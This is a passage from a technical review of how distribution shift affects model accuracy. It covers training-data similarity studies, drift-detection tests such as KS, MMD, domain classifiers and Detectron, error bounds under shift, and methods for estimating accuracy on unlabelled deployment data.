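Comparing tasks mixes similarity with difficulty. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, avoided this by keeping the test fixed and changing the training data. They compared word frequencies using a measure called unigram cross-entropy:

UCE = −sum over benchmark words w of Q(w) × log₂ P(w)

Q(w) is the word's share of all words in the benchmark, and P(w) is its share in the training data. A lower UCE means a closer match. If every benchmark word became half as common in the training data, UCE would rise by one bit.

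The team trained models of up to 3.36 billion parameters from scratch on different collections of web text. For the largest model, they compared three collections on eight benchmarks, and the collection with the lower UCE always gave higher accuracy. Random guessing would put three collections in the right order one time in six.

These collections also differ in quality and subject, so the team ran a more controlled test within a single collection, DCLM. They ranked its documents by how much each one improved the word match with seven benchmarks. They then trained 1.34-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of text from the top 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the documents. Accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose by about 14 percentage points for each one-bit reduction in UCE. Accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no such trend, which suggests the filter was not just selecting better text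 in general.

This is good evidence that training data closer to a benchmark can raise accuracy on it. But it doesn't show which inputs or tasks one finished model will fail on, which is what an evaluator wants to know. Yauney and colleagues studied that question and found no reliable pattern.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed images from the training data of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. They used LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million image–caption pairs from the web. One of their tests was ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same kinds of object as the ImageNet photographs. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches that had no similar image in LAION-400M, and up to 69% of those that had a near-duplicate.

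Researchers took a version of LAION with 200 million images, removed the 50 to 150 million most similar to the test set, and retrained CLIP. Accuracy fell much more than when they removed the same number at random. This seemed to confirm that similarity has a strong effect, but cuts this large remove many images that only loosely resemble the test set, as well as close matches.

The team therefore removed images from LAION more precisely. For each test image, they found the closest image in ImageNet's much smaller training set, then removed every LAION image that was closer than that. The test images were now as far from CLIP's training data as from ImageNet's. The retrained CLIP lost only a little accuracy on the corresponding tests. It should have lost most of its advantage over ImageNet-trained models on sketches if close matches were the main reason for that advantage.

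The rise from 35% to 69% therefore probably overstates how much close matches help. Sketches with near-duplicates online may also show common objects in standard poses, which would make them easier for any model. The experiment shows that two models can have equally distant nearest neighbours and very different accuracy, so nearest-neighbour distance is a poor way to compare models trained on different data. It doesn't refute the neighbourhood argument, because CLIP still had many training images at moderate distances.

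### Measuring the answer instead of the question

If familiar-looking questions can be difficult, the model's answers may be more informative than how familiar the questions look. In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) tested this using templates for problems in school mathematics, finance and engineering. Each template fixes the solution steps but lets the names, numbers and other details vary. For example, a template might produce questions about how long someone takes to peel and cook some food, with a different cook, food and speed each time.

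For each template, the team collected up to 200 correct answers from the model being tested. They represented each answer as the average of the model's internal representations of its tokens, taken from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. They measured the Mahalanobis distance from each new answer to this reference set. For comparison, they also measured the distance from each new question to questions the model had answered correctly. The table shows the AUROC of each distance for identifying wrong answers.

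| Model | Problems | Distance of question | Distance of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Mathematics | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| | Finance | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| | Engineering | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| | Finance | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| | Engineering | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mathematics | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| | Finance | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| | Engineering | 0.58 | 0.71 |

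The comparison favours the answers because the team represented each question by averaging its token vectors before the network processed them, which discards word order. Questions from one template also share most of their wording, so the distances between their averages are small. A better representation of the question might predict errors more accurately.

A wrong answer can also contain visibly different calculations. For Llama 3.1 8B, counting the edits needed to turn a new answer into the closest correct one gave an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.78. The answer's perplexity was no better than guessing, at 0.44 to 0.48.

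The method compares a model's wrong answers with its correct ones, so it doesn't show whether the wrong answers are far from the training data. It also works only after the model has answered, and it requires enough labels to build the reference set. It is therefore better suited to checking answers to a recurring type of problem than to forecasting accuracy.

Mondorf and colleagues also used the distances to search for difficult versions of each mathematics problem. Qwen 2.5 72B's accuracy was 9.0% lower on the versions the search explored than on the original problems, and 2.2% lower on randomly chosen versions. A developer who tests a model only on random variations could therefore overestimate its reliability.

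### New combinations of familiar steps

Many language models write out intermediate steps before answering, which researchers call *chain-of-thought* reasoning. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that this reasoning works by reproducing patterns from the training data, and fails as inputs become less like that data. They tested this by training small models from scratch on artificial puzzles, so they controlled everything the models had seen.

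The puzzles use two operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each puzzle applies two operations in a row, and the model has to write the intermediate string as well as the final one.

The models got every puzzle completely right when its combination of operations had appeared in training. When the team trained them on three of the four possible combinations and tested them on the fourth, which moved the first letter twice, they got only 0.01% completely right. Their intermediate steps were always correct, but their final answers were almost always wrong.

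The reverse happened when the team trained models to replace letters and then move one letter, but tested them on the opposite order. The intermediate steps were always wrong and the final answers always right, because both orders give the same result (APPLE becomes CCYRN either way). Measuring only the final answers would have hidden this failure. However, the models quickly learned new combinations when examples of them made up about 0.015% of the data in further training.

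Zhao and colleagues support their argument with an inequality:

expected test error ≤ observed training error + 2B × TV + B × √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

B is the largest possible loss, TV is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the allowed chance that the inequality fails. If B is 1, the limit is above 1 whenever TV exceeds one half. TV is 1 for a combination that never occurs in training, so the inequality allows any error rate, including zero, and doesn't predict the failures in the experiment.

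The inequality also requires that the model be chosen independently of the training examples. A model that memorised those examples and guessed everywhere else would have no training error but a high error on new examples, even if the training and deployment distributions were identical.

The puzzles test a broad claim on models that have seen only two operations. Training on so few operations does little to teach a model how to combine operations in general, whereas a model trained on the web has seen many kinds of problem. The paper also reports that performance depended on the training distribution in larger models, including LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B. But it cites other research in which chain-of-thought reasoning partly improved performance on unfamiliar tasks, especially those that need long reasoning. Other studies it cites found that language models generalise reliably when the familiar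 and unfamiliar data share an underlying structure. The experiments show that a narrowly trained model can fail on a new combination of familiar steps, but they don't measure how often broadly trained models fail in this way.

### When the training data is secret

The studies that measured density or word frequency in language models' training data used models of at most 12 billion parameters, because they needed access to that data. Mondorf and colleagues could test models of up to 72 billion parameters, but even these are well behind the strongest models of 2026. The results may not hold for those stronger models. In Merullo and colleagues' study, for example, the smallest model needed the most repetitions of a fact.

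An evaluator who has a model's weights but not its training data can try to estimate what the data contained. Merullo and colleagues found that how well a linear function fits a type of fact roughly indicates how often the names in those facts occurred in training. They learned this relationship from OLMo and used it to estimate word counts for GPT-J. About 65% of the estimates for the answers, such as "Paris", were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% when they used the model's probabilities and accuracy instead and 31% when they always guessed the average. When they learned the relationship from GPT-J and applied it to OLMo, the advantage was smaller, with 49% compared with 41% for the average.

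Individual estimates could be far off. The true count for Princess Diana was 27,094, but the method estimated 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's. Estimates this rough might separate very common names from rare ones, but are too imprecise to show whether a fact has passed a threshold such as 1,000 occurrences.

An evaluator who has only the model's answers, without its weights or training data, can still count the edits between a new answer and known correct ones. Mondorf and colleagues found that written solutions could replace the model's own correct answers as the reference set, with a moderate loss of predictive power.

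A public collection such as the Pile could also stand in for an undisclosed training set, since much of the text used to train large models comes from the web. But a question that is far from the Pile may be close to books, private data or AI-generated text that the developer used. A public collection would also lack the post-training data that shapes a chatbot's behaviour, which a later section discusses. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore urge researchers to insist that developers release enough detail to reconstruct the full training data.

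## How can one test whether two datasets differ in a way that matters?

Comparing a whole batch of deployment inputs with the training data can reveal changes that no single input would show. For example, if the share of night images rises from 10% in training to 20% in deployment, each night image still resembles images in the training data. Statistical tests detect such changes reliably when the batch is large enough, but most of them test only whether the data has changed, not whether the model has become less accurate.

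### Two-sample tests

A *two-sample test* measures how different the two sets of inputs are, then calculates a *p-value*, the chance of a difference at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. Evaluators often raise an alarm when the p-value is below 0.05, which gives a false alarm in 5% of tests where the distribution has not changed.

For a single feature, such as age, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the share of inputs below each possible value in the two datasets and finds the largest gap. An evaluator can test several features separately, but must use a stricter p-value threshold because every extra test is another chance of a false alarm. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 10 features, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.005 for each test.

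*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares all the features together. It uses a similarity score, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Evaluators often set σ to the median distance between inputs. The estimate is:

MMD² = average k over pairs of training inputs + average k over pairs of deployment inputs − 2 × average k over pairs with one of each

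If the average similarity is 0.6 within each dataset and 0.4 between them, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4. If the average similarity is 0.6 both within and between the datasets, MMD² is 0.

A *permutation test* turns this number into a p-value. The evaluator pools the two sets, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates MMD². If the inputs came from the same distribution, the original MMD² should be typical of the shuffled values. If 12 of 1,000 shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is about 0.013.

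A *domain classifier* is a model trained to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. If it can do this better than chance on inputs it has not seen, the two sets differ. Suppose an evaluator has 200 images from each set, trains the classifier on 100 of each, and tests it on the other 200. If the sets did not differ, the classifier would be right on about 100 of the test images. If it is right on 116, an accuracy of 58%, the probability of doing at least that well by chance (the p-value) is about 0.014, so the evaluator concludes that the two sets differ. With only 50 test images, the same accuracy would give a p-value of 0.16, which is weak evidence.

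A domain classifier can learn which features have changed, unlike the detectors that use only familiar data. The evaluator can also see what the change looks like by examining the inputs that the classifier most confidently assigns to the deployment set.

### The "Failing Loudly" comparison

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) made an early systematic comparison of these tests in *Failing Loudly*. They changed the test sets of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs) in known ways, by adding noise, rotating or shifting images, removing examples of one class, or making tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. They varied the strength of the change, the share of images affected (10%, 50% or 100%) and the number of images available to the detector.

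They also compared ways of reducing each image to fewer numbers before testing. The table shows, for four of the detectors, the share of simulated shifts each one found at a significance level of 5%.

| Detector | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the model's output probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
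| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best overall method applied KS tests to the probabilities that the original image classifier gave to each class. Anyone who runs a classifier already has these probabilities. The domain classifier did poorly with few images, because it has to learn the difference between the datasets from half of them. Every method had trouble detecting small shifts. With 1,000 images, the best method detected 96% of large shifts but only 40% of small ones.

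Later results suggest that this ranking depends on the data. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) compared seven existing detectors on three natural shifts and found that none was clearly best. With 50 images, KS tests on output probabilities detected one shift 87% of the time and another 12%.

### Significant but harmless

A p-value depends on sample size as well as the size of the change. Suppose the share of night images in the camera example rises from 10% to 12%. If the model is 95% accurate by day and 70% accurate by night, its overall accuracy falls by half a percentage point. If the evaluator compares 1,000 images from each period, a standard test of the two shares gives a p-value of about 0.15. With 10,000 from each, the p-value is about 0.000006, although the loss of accuracy is the same.

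Real datasets are rarely identical, so a test on a large enough sample will nearly always detect a difference. Rabanser and colleagues found one even between the original MNIST training and test images, a split that researchers usually treat as random. The training images of the digit 6 tilt slightly to the right, and a KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The difference did not appear to harm the classifier.

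Large differences can also be harmless, so ignoring small ones would not solve the problem. In another of their tests, a classifier learned to recognise 100 objects from photographs of one side and was then tested on photographs of the other. The detectors correctly found a clear shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest checking whether a shift is harmful by labelling a few deployment inputs, starting with those the domain classifier ranks as most distinctive. If the model is wrong on many of them, the shift is probably harmful. In their experiments, this meant labelling 0.1% to 1% of the images in the sample. However, these inputs may be harder than the rest, so accuracy on them may understate accuracy on the whole batch.

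### A bound on deployment error

In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) derived a limit on how much error a difference between two distributions can cause. For a model f that sorts inputs into two classes:

R(f; Q) ≤ R(f; P) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

As before, R(f; P) is the error on the training distribution and R(f; Q) is the error in deployment.

The divergence d(P, Q) depends on the class of models, such as all linear classifiers. Any two models in the class disagree on some share of training inputs and some share of deployment inputs. Half the divergence is the largest gap between these two shares for any pair of models. If one pair disagrees on 5% of training inputs and 20% of deployment inputs, and no other pair has a wider gap, then half the divergence is 0.15. Calculating the divergence requires inputs from both distributions but no labels.

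The last term, λ, is the sum of the errors on P and Q of h*, the single model with the lowest combined error. If h* has an error of 3% on P and 4% on Q, λ is 7%. A model f with an error of 8% on the training distribution would then have a deployment error of at most 8% + 15% + 7% = 30%.

The proof compares f with h*. When f is wrong on a deployment input, either h* is also wrong or the two models disagree. The deployment error of f is therefore at most the deployment error of h* plus the share of deployment inputs on which they disagree. By the definition of d, this share is at most ½ d larger than the share of training inputs on which they disagree. The models can disagree on a training input only if at least one of them is wrong, so the training share is at most the sum of their training errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

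An evaluator can't calculate λ without deployment labels, because it includes an error on the deployment distribution. If every right answer were reversed while the inputs stayed the same, d would be zero and only λ would rise. Ben-David and colleagues treated λ as negligible in their experiments on classifying product reviews as positive or negative. They thought one classifier should work well for all products, because words of praise and complaint mean much the same in each. They acknowledge that anyone with enough labelled deployment data to estimate λ would have little need to adapt a model from elsewhere.

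The bound is also usually too loose to be useful, partly because d reflects the worst pair of models in the class, even if neither resembles the model in use. A flexible class may contain two models that agree on all the training inputs and disagree on all the deployment inputs. Half the divergence is then 1, so the bound allows any error rate.

Estimating d from samples adds another term, which depends on the number of inputs and on the *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible the class of models is. The product-review classifiers had a VC dimension of 1,601, and the team had at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews of each kind of product. With 5,000 of each and 95% confidence, the extra term is about 9.7, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take nearly 100 million reviews of each kind.

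Ben-David and colleagues therefore approximated the divergence by training a linear domain classifier to tell reviews of different products apart. This can only underestimate the divergence, so it doesn't give a valid limit on error. For models trained on book or DVD reviews and tested on clothing reviews, the approximate distance alone was still well above one half, the error rate of random guessing. Error was higher for more distant products, but a later section describes tests in which distances between datasets predicted accuracy poorly.

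Developers can try to reduce the divergence by training a network to give both sets of inputs similar embeddings. Zhao warns that this can increase λ if it removes information the model needs to find the right answer.

### A tighter bound from disagreement

The worst pair of models matters less if the evaluator considers only the model in use. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, keep that model fixed and train one other, called a critic. The critic learns to agree with the model on training inputs and to disagree with it on deployment inputs. Apart from a term for sampling error, their bound is:

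deployment error ≤ training-distribution error + (disagreement on deployment inputs − disagreement on training inputs)

For example, if the model's training-distribution error is 8%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of training inputs and 22% of deployment inputs, the bound is 28%.

This bound replaces λ with the assumption that the right answers depart from the model's answers no more than the critic's do, measured by the same difference in disagreement. Rosenfeld and Garg justify this by arguing that a real change is unlikely to be as damaging as one chosen to make the model fail. On 11 image benchmarks, the bound held in 98.9% of cases and differed from the true error by an average of 15 percentage points. The bound held in only 75% of cases when developers had trained the network to make the two sets of inputs look alike.

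The evaluator also has to train the critic well. If the critic finds too little disagreement, the limit will be low but may be wrong. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) traces this problem to the loss functions used to train critics.

### Testing for harmful shift without new labels

Ginsberg and colleagues' method, Detectron, uses disagreement between models to test for *harmful shift*, meaning a shift that may make the model less accurate. It needs the labelled training data and a batch of deployment inputs, but no deployment labels. If many models fit the training data equally well but give different answers on the new inputs, the training data doesn't determine the answers for those inputs.

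The test has four steps:

1. Train a new model to fit the training data while disagreeing with the original on as many deployment inputs as possible. Agreement on the training data takes priority. With 20 deployment inputs, each disagreement counts for 1/21 of a training example, so all 20 together are worth less than one.
2. Set aside the inputs on which the models disagree, and train another model to disagree on the rest. Repeat this with up to five models, then record the share of inputs on which any of them disagreed.
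3. Do the same with held-out inputs from the training distribution, using 100 random batches of the same size.
4. Raise an alarm if the disagreement on the deployment batch is higher than on 95 of the 100 held-out batches.

The comparison with held-out batches is necessary because flexible models can learn to disagree on almost any small set of inputs. A second version of the test uses the entropy of the models' average prediction instead of the share of disagreements, and was usually more sensitive.

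Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on a newer collection of images made to resemble CIFAR10, tumour images from different hospitals, and heart-disease records from different countries. The table shows how often each method detected the shift with 10 and 50 inputs, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Method | New CIFAR10-style images | Tumour images | Heart records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron (entropy) | 35% / 92% | 97% / 100% | 45% / 100% |
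| Several independently trained models (entropy) | 33% / 68% | 14% / 82% | 13% / 64% |
| KS tests on output probabilities | 7% / 12% | 16% / 87% | 13% / 46% |
| Domain classifier | 3% / 4% | 11% / 59% | 15% / 98% |
| MMD with a learned similarity score | 24% / 5% | 42% / 69% | 9% / 27% |

Detectron was the most sensitive in every column, and its advantage was greatest on the tumour images when only 10 inputs were used. All three shifts had substantially lowered the original model's accuracy, so the results show that Detectron can detect harmful shifts quickly, but not how often it would ignore harmless ones.

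Disagreement also doesn't always indicate error, because the original model may be right on inputs where other models could reasonably differ. It may also be wrong where they all agree, if the right answers have changed or the models are too simple to represent the alternatives. Ginsberg and colleagues acknowledge the problem with simple models. Their method also assumes covariate shift, so it can't detect a shift in which only the right answers change.

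### Tracking the errors themselves

An evaluator who receives some deployment labels can measure harm directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test for this situation. It requires labelled held-out data and the right answers for at least some deployment inputs, although these can arrive late. The user chooses how large an increase in error to tolerate, and the test raises an alarm when:

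lower limit on deployment error > upper limit on training-distribution error + tolerance

In the camera example, the model had an error of 7.5% on 1,000 held-out images. Suppose the upper limit on its true error is 10% and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. The alarm then sounds when the evaluator can be confident that deployment error is above 15%. If half the new images are taken at night, the true error is 17.5%, which is harmful by this definition. Even a single test would need about 900 labelled deployment images to show that the error is above 15%.

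Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. If an evaluator runs an independent test at the 5% level every day for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79%. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use confidence limits that are valid at all times simultaneously, so an evaluator can check them after every new label while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, such as 5%. However, these limits are wider than those for a single test.

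Their experiments show why people should not judge by eye how harmful a change in the data is. They trained a network on clean MNIST digits, then tested it on digits that were blurred, moved sideways or covered with a zigzag line. Only moving the digits consistently raised the error by more than the tolerance of 10 percentage points, although it probably looks like the least serious change to a person.

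The basic test tracks the average error since monitoring began, so if the deployment distribution keeps changing, a long period of good performance can delay an alarm. Suppose the cameras have an error of 7.5% on their first 10,000 images, then 27.5% on later ones. The average reaches 15% only after another 6,000 images. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at each input and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. This weakens the guarantee, because false alarms will eventually occur, but the average wait for one is at least 1/δ inputs, where δ is the false-alarm rate of each test. A follow-up, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), shows that its own method detects more harmful shifts sooner on average.

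### Do alarms mean lost accuracy?

The best evidence comes from experiments with known changes, which don't show what share of alarms on deployed systems coincide with lost accuracy. That share depends heavily on how common harmless changes are. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 weekly batches contain a harmful shift, 450 a harmless one and 500 none. If a detector raises an alarm for 90% of the harmful shifts, 80% of the harmless ones and 5% of the unchanged batches, it will raise 430 alarms, of which only 45 coincide with lost accuracy. The 80% rate is realistic, given how many harmless shifts set off the detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tested.

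Some common detectors also raise alarms when nothing has changed. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records, drawing every daily batch from the same data. The population stability index, which compares how values fall into bins and is widely used in lending, raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records and on 29 days with batches of 100. With 200 records, it raised alarms on an average of 1.6 days, and with 300 or more, it raised none in most settings. Small batches fill the bins unevenly by chance, and the usual alarm threshold of 0.2 doesn't account for this.

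Singh's results for the other detectors are less reliable. The KS and MMD tests averaged at most 0.4 false alarms in 30 days, but even a single correctly calibrated test run daily at the 5% level should average 1.5. Singh also credits the Bonferroni correction with reducing false alarms, but the published counts are identical with and without it.

Monitoring errors instead of inputs doesn't guarantee fewer false alarms. In *What Changed?* (2026), a popular error-rate detector with default settings raised an alarm in 80% of runs where nothing had changed. A domain classifier in the same experiments detected covariate shift within 1,000 inputs but missed every concept shift in two standard tests. According to the paper, the right response depends on the kind of shift, because retraining can be wasteful or even harmful if only the inputs have changed. An alarm alone also doesn't show whether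 the population changed or the data pipeline broke, a problem discussed in a later section.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes. *DriftGuard* (2026), which monitors supply-chain demand forecasts, found a similar trade-off between methods. Statistical tests detected changes in 6 days but raised more false alarms, while a detector based on forecast errors took 12 days and caught 92% of the changes.

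The delay can be harmful in medicine. *KAISEN* (2026) introduced artificial changes into 48 runs of clinical risk models and then raised the alarm threshold from four standard deviations to eight. The average time between false alarms rose from 10 monitoring periods to 52. But detections fell from 41 to 38, and among the detected changes, the number of patients scored by a degraded model before the alarm rose from about 1,800 to 3,400.

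## How can accuracy be estimated on unlabelled deployment data?

Someone deciding whether to use a model usually wants an estimate of its accuracy, but a test for shift produces an alarm or a p-value. Without deployment labels, an evaluator can estimate accuracy by reweighting the held-out results, learning how accuracy varies with the distance between datasets, or using the model's confidence and its agreement with other models. Each method assumes that some relationship in the training distribution still holds in deployment. Researchers usually judge the methods by their *estimation error*, the absolute difference between estimated and true accuracy in percentage points, averaged over many tests.

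### Reweighting the held-out results

*Importance weighting* gives more weight to held-out examples that are more common in deployment. The weight of an input is its deployment density divided by its training density:

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

estimated accuracy = (1/n) × sum of w(x) over the held-out examples the model got right

In the camera example, the developer had 900 day images and 100 night images, and the customer takes half of their pictures at night. Each day image gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 and each night image a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The 855 correct day images count for 475 and the 70 correct night images for 350. The estimate is 825 / 1,000 = 82.5%, which is the true deployment accuracy.

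The estimate is less precise than one from 1,000 labelled deployment images, because half of it depends on only 100 night images. Statisticians describe this loss by the *effective sample size*:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Here the effective sample size is 1,000² / 2,778 = 360. The standard error rises from 0.8 percentage points for the ordinary held-out accuracy to 2.3 points for the weighted accuracy. If only 10 of the 1,000 held-out images had been taken at night, each would have a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would be about 40.

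Real inputs rarely fall into two known groups, so the evaluator has to estimate the weights. They can do this by training a domain classifier on equal numbers of training and deployment inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability c of coming from deployment, the input's weight is c / (1 − c). A classifier that gave the true probabilities would give night images a probability of 5/6, and so a weight of 5. But if the classifier can separate the two datasets completely, every held-out example gets a weight of zero, and reweighting can't produce an accuracy estimate.

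Importance weighting assumes covariate shift, and also that every kind of deployment input occurs in the training data. Suppose a customer's pictures are 40% day, 40% night and 20% thermal, and the developer has no thermal images. The day and night images that the model classifies correctly make up 66% of the total, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from 66% to 86%, depending on how many thermal images it classifies correctly. An evaluator who rescales the weights to average 1, as is common, would get 82.5%, which is the accuracy on the day and night images alone. Before rescaling, the weights average only 0.8, which shows that a fifth of the deployment data is of a kind missing from the held-out set.

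Under label shift, the evaluator weights each example by how much more common its class is in deployment. The class frequencies in deployment are unknown, but the evaluator can estimate them from the model's predictions. The medical test described earlier clears 99% of healthy people and flags 80% of sick people. If a share s of people are sick, the test should flag 0.8s + 0.01(1 − s) of them all. If it flags 16.8%, then s is 20%, and the estimated accuracy is 95.2%.

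The evaluator has to choose between these two kinds of weight but cannot tell from the inputs which is right. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) give an example in which the same inputs imply different accuracies under covariate shift and label shift. They also prove that no estimator works for every shift, as the next section explains.

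### Learning from artificial shifts

An evaluator can also look for a general relationship between distance and accuracy. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, treated each dataset as a single data point in a regression. They made the datasets by replacing the backgrounds of labelled images with patches of other photographs and applying random combinations of changes, such as rotating the images or adjusting their brightness. The labels stayed the same, so they could calculate the classifier's accuracy on each altered set. They made 3,000 of these sets for handwritten digits.

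They measured how far each set was from the training data using the *Fréchet distance*, which compares the means μ and covariance matrices Σ of the embeddings:

FD = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + trace(Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P Σ_Q)^½)

With a single feature, the Fréchet distance is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. On the altered sets, its rank correlation with accuracy was about −0.91.

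The regression was less reliable on real datasets. A linear version predicted 26.3% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, close to the true 25.5%. But it predicted 50.1% on another set of digits, where the true accuracy was 64.1%, and 79.8% on a set of object photographs, where the true accuracy was 93.4%. The share of predictions with confidence above 0.7 was a much better estimate for the object photographs (93.3%) but a much worse one for the house numbers (10.1%).

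The method assumes that a natural shift lowers accuracy by as much as an artificial shift of the same size. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) tested this with a range of ImageNet classifiers. They fitted regressions on artificially altered images, then used them to predict accuracy on naturally shifted images, such as sketches, artistic renderings, video frames and newly collected photographs. Accuracy on these images was on average 23 percentage points lower than on ordinary ImageNet images.

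Fréchet distance, maximum mean discrepancy and the performance of a domain classifier all failed to predict these changes reliably. Most measures gave some information about new types of artificial shift, but on natural shifts they did worse than using the model's average confidence as the estimate. A distance between datasets includes differences that don't affect the model, as with the tissue images from different hospitals, and the share of such differences can vary between kinds of shift.

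### Using the model's confidence

Average confidence is a natural estimate of accuracy, because the two are equal when a model is calibrated. Neural networks are often overconfident, though, especially on unfamiliar data. Guillory and colleagues therefore used the change in average confidence, which they call *difference of confidences* (DoC):

estimated accuracy = held-out accuracy − (average held-out confidence − average deployment confidence)

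This assumes the model is overconfident by the same amount on both datasets. A second version uses the artificial shifts to learn how much accuracy falls for each point of lost confidence. Guillory and colleagues report that DoC reduced prediction error by more than 46% on several difficult natural shifts.

The assumption fails if accuracy falls much faster than confidence, as Qwen2.5-Coder's did on unfamiliar code. DoC would have missed most of that fall.

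Garg and colleagues proposed *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which counts confident predictions instead of averaging confidence:

1. Find the confidence threshold at which the share of held-out examples below it equals the model's held-out error.
2. Estimate deployment accuracy as the share of deployment inputs above that threshold.

For example, suppose a model classifies eight of ten held-out images correctly, with these confidences:

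| Data | Confidence on each image | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.62 | 0.875 |
| Deployment | 0.98, 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.83, 0.79, 0.75, 0.70, 0.66, 0.58 | 0.803 |

The held-out error is 20%, so two of the held-out images must fall below the threshold, as they do at 0.78. Six of the ten deployment images are above 0.78, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 60%. Average confidence gives 80.3%, and DoC gives 80 − (87.5 − 80.3) = 72.8%. ATC estimates overall accuracy without identifying which answers are wrong. It uses only the number of held-out errors, so the two held-out images below the threshold need not be the two that the model got wrong.

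ATC assumes that the share of inputs below the threshold still equals the error rate in deployment. Garg and colleagues studied when this holds using a simple classifier with two features. The first always indicates the right class, while the second is only correlated with it, as the background of a photograph is with the animal shown. Given enough data, ATC's estimate was exact if only the strength of that correlation changed, but too high if the range of the first feature also shrank.

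In their experiments, ATC was usually much more accurate than the earlier methods. The table shows some of the estimation errors, with ATC measuring confidence by entropy instead of the highest probability. The team first applied *temperature scaling*, which divides the model's scores by a constant so that its confidence on held-out data better matches its accuracy.

| Shift | Importance weighting | DoC | ATC |
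|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.5 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR10, newly collected images | 5.7 | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Living-17, familiar kinds of animal | 11.1 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new kinds of animal | 27.0 | 25.7 | 11.4 |

The version of importance weighting in this table reweights held-out examples using the model's confidence instead of the image. The weights therefore depend on only one number per example, but the method assumes that the model is equally accurate at a given confidence on the held-out and deployment data.

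Living-17 has 17 broad classes of animal. In its harder test, every class contains kinds of animal that were not in the training data, as if a model trained on some breeds of dog were tested on others. Garg and colleagues also fitted the regression version of DoC on shifted images of familiar kinds. This reduced its error on new kinds from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC's error was 10.2 points without any regression. Labelled examples of one shift can therefore be of limited help in predicting the effect of another.

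### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Two models that give different answers to the same question can't both be right, so their disagreement contains information about their errors. One simple method is to train the same network twice from different random starting points and use the rate at which the two models agree on the deployment data as the estimate of accuracy. This works if the models are well calibrated on that data, but after a shift they often aren't.

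In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues showed how to use agreement without that condition. Earlier work had plotted many models' accuracy on a shifted dataset against their held-out accuracy and found that the points often lie close to a straight line. Baek and colleagues found that the same is often true of agreement between pairs of neural networks, and that the two lines have nearly the same slope and intercept. They tested hundreds of networks on more than 20 benchmarks.

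The evaluator can find the agreement line without deployment labels, then use it to convert held-out accuracy into deployment accuracy. The line is straight only after a *probit* transformation, which replaces each percentage with the corresponding point on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of images in the style of CIFAR10, the agreement line was:

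probit(deployment agreement) = 0.857 × probit(held-out agreement) − 0.205

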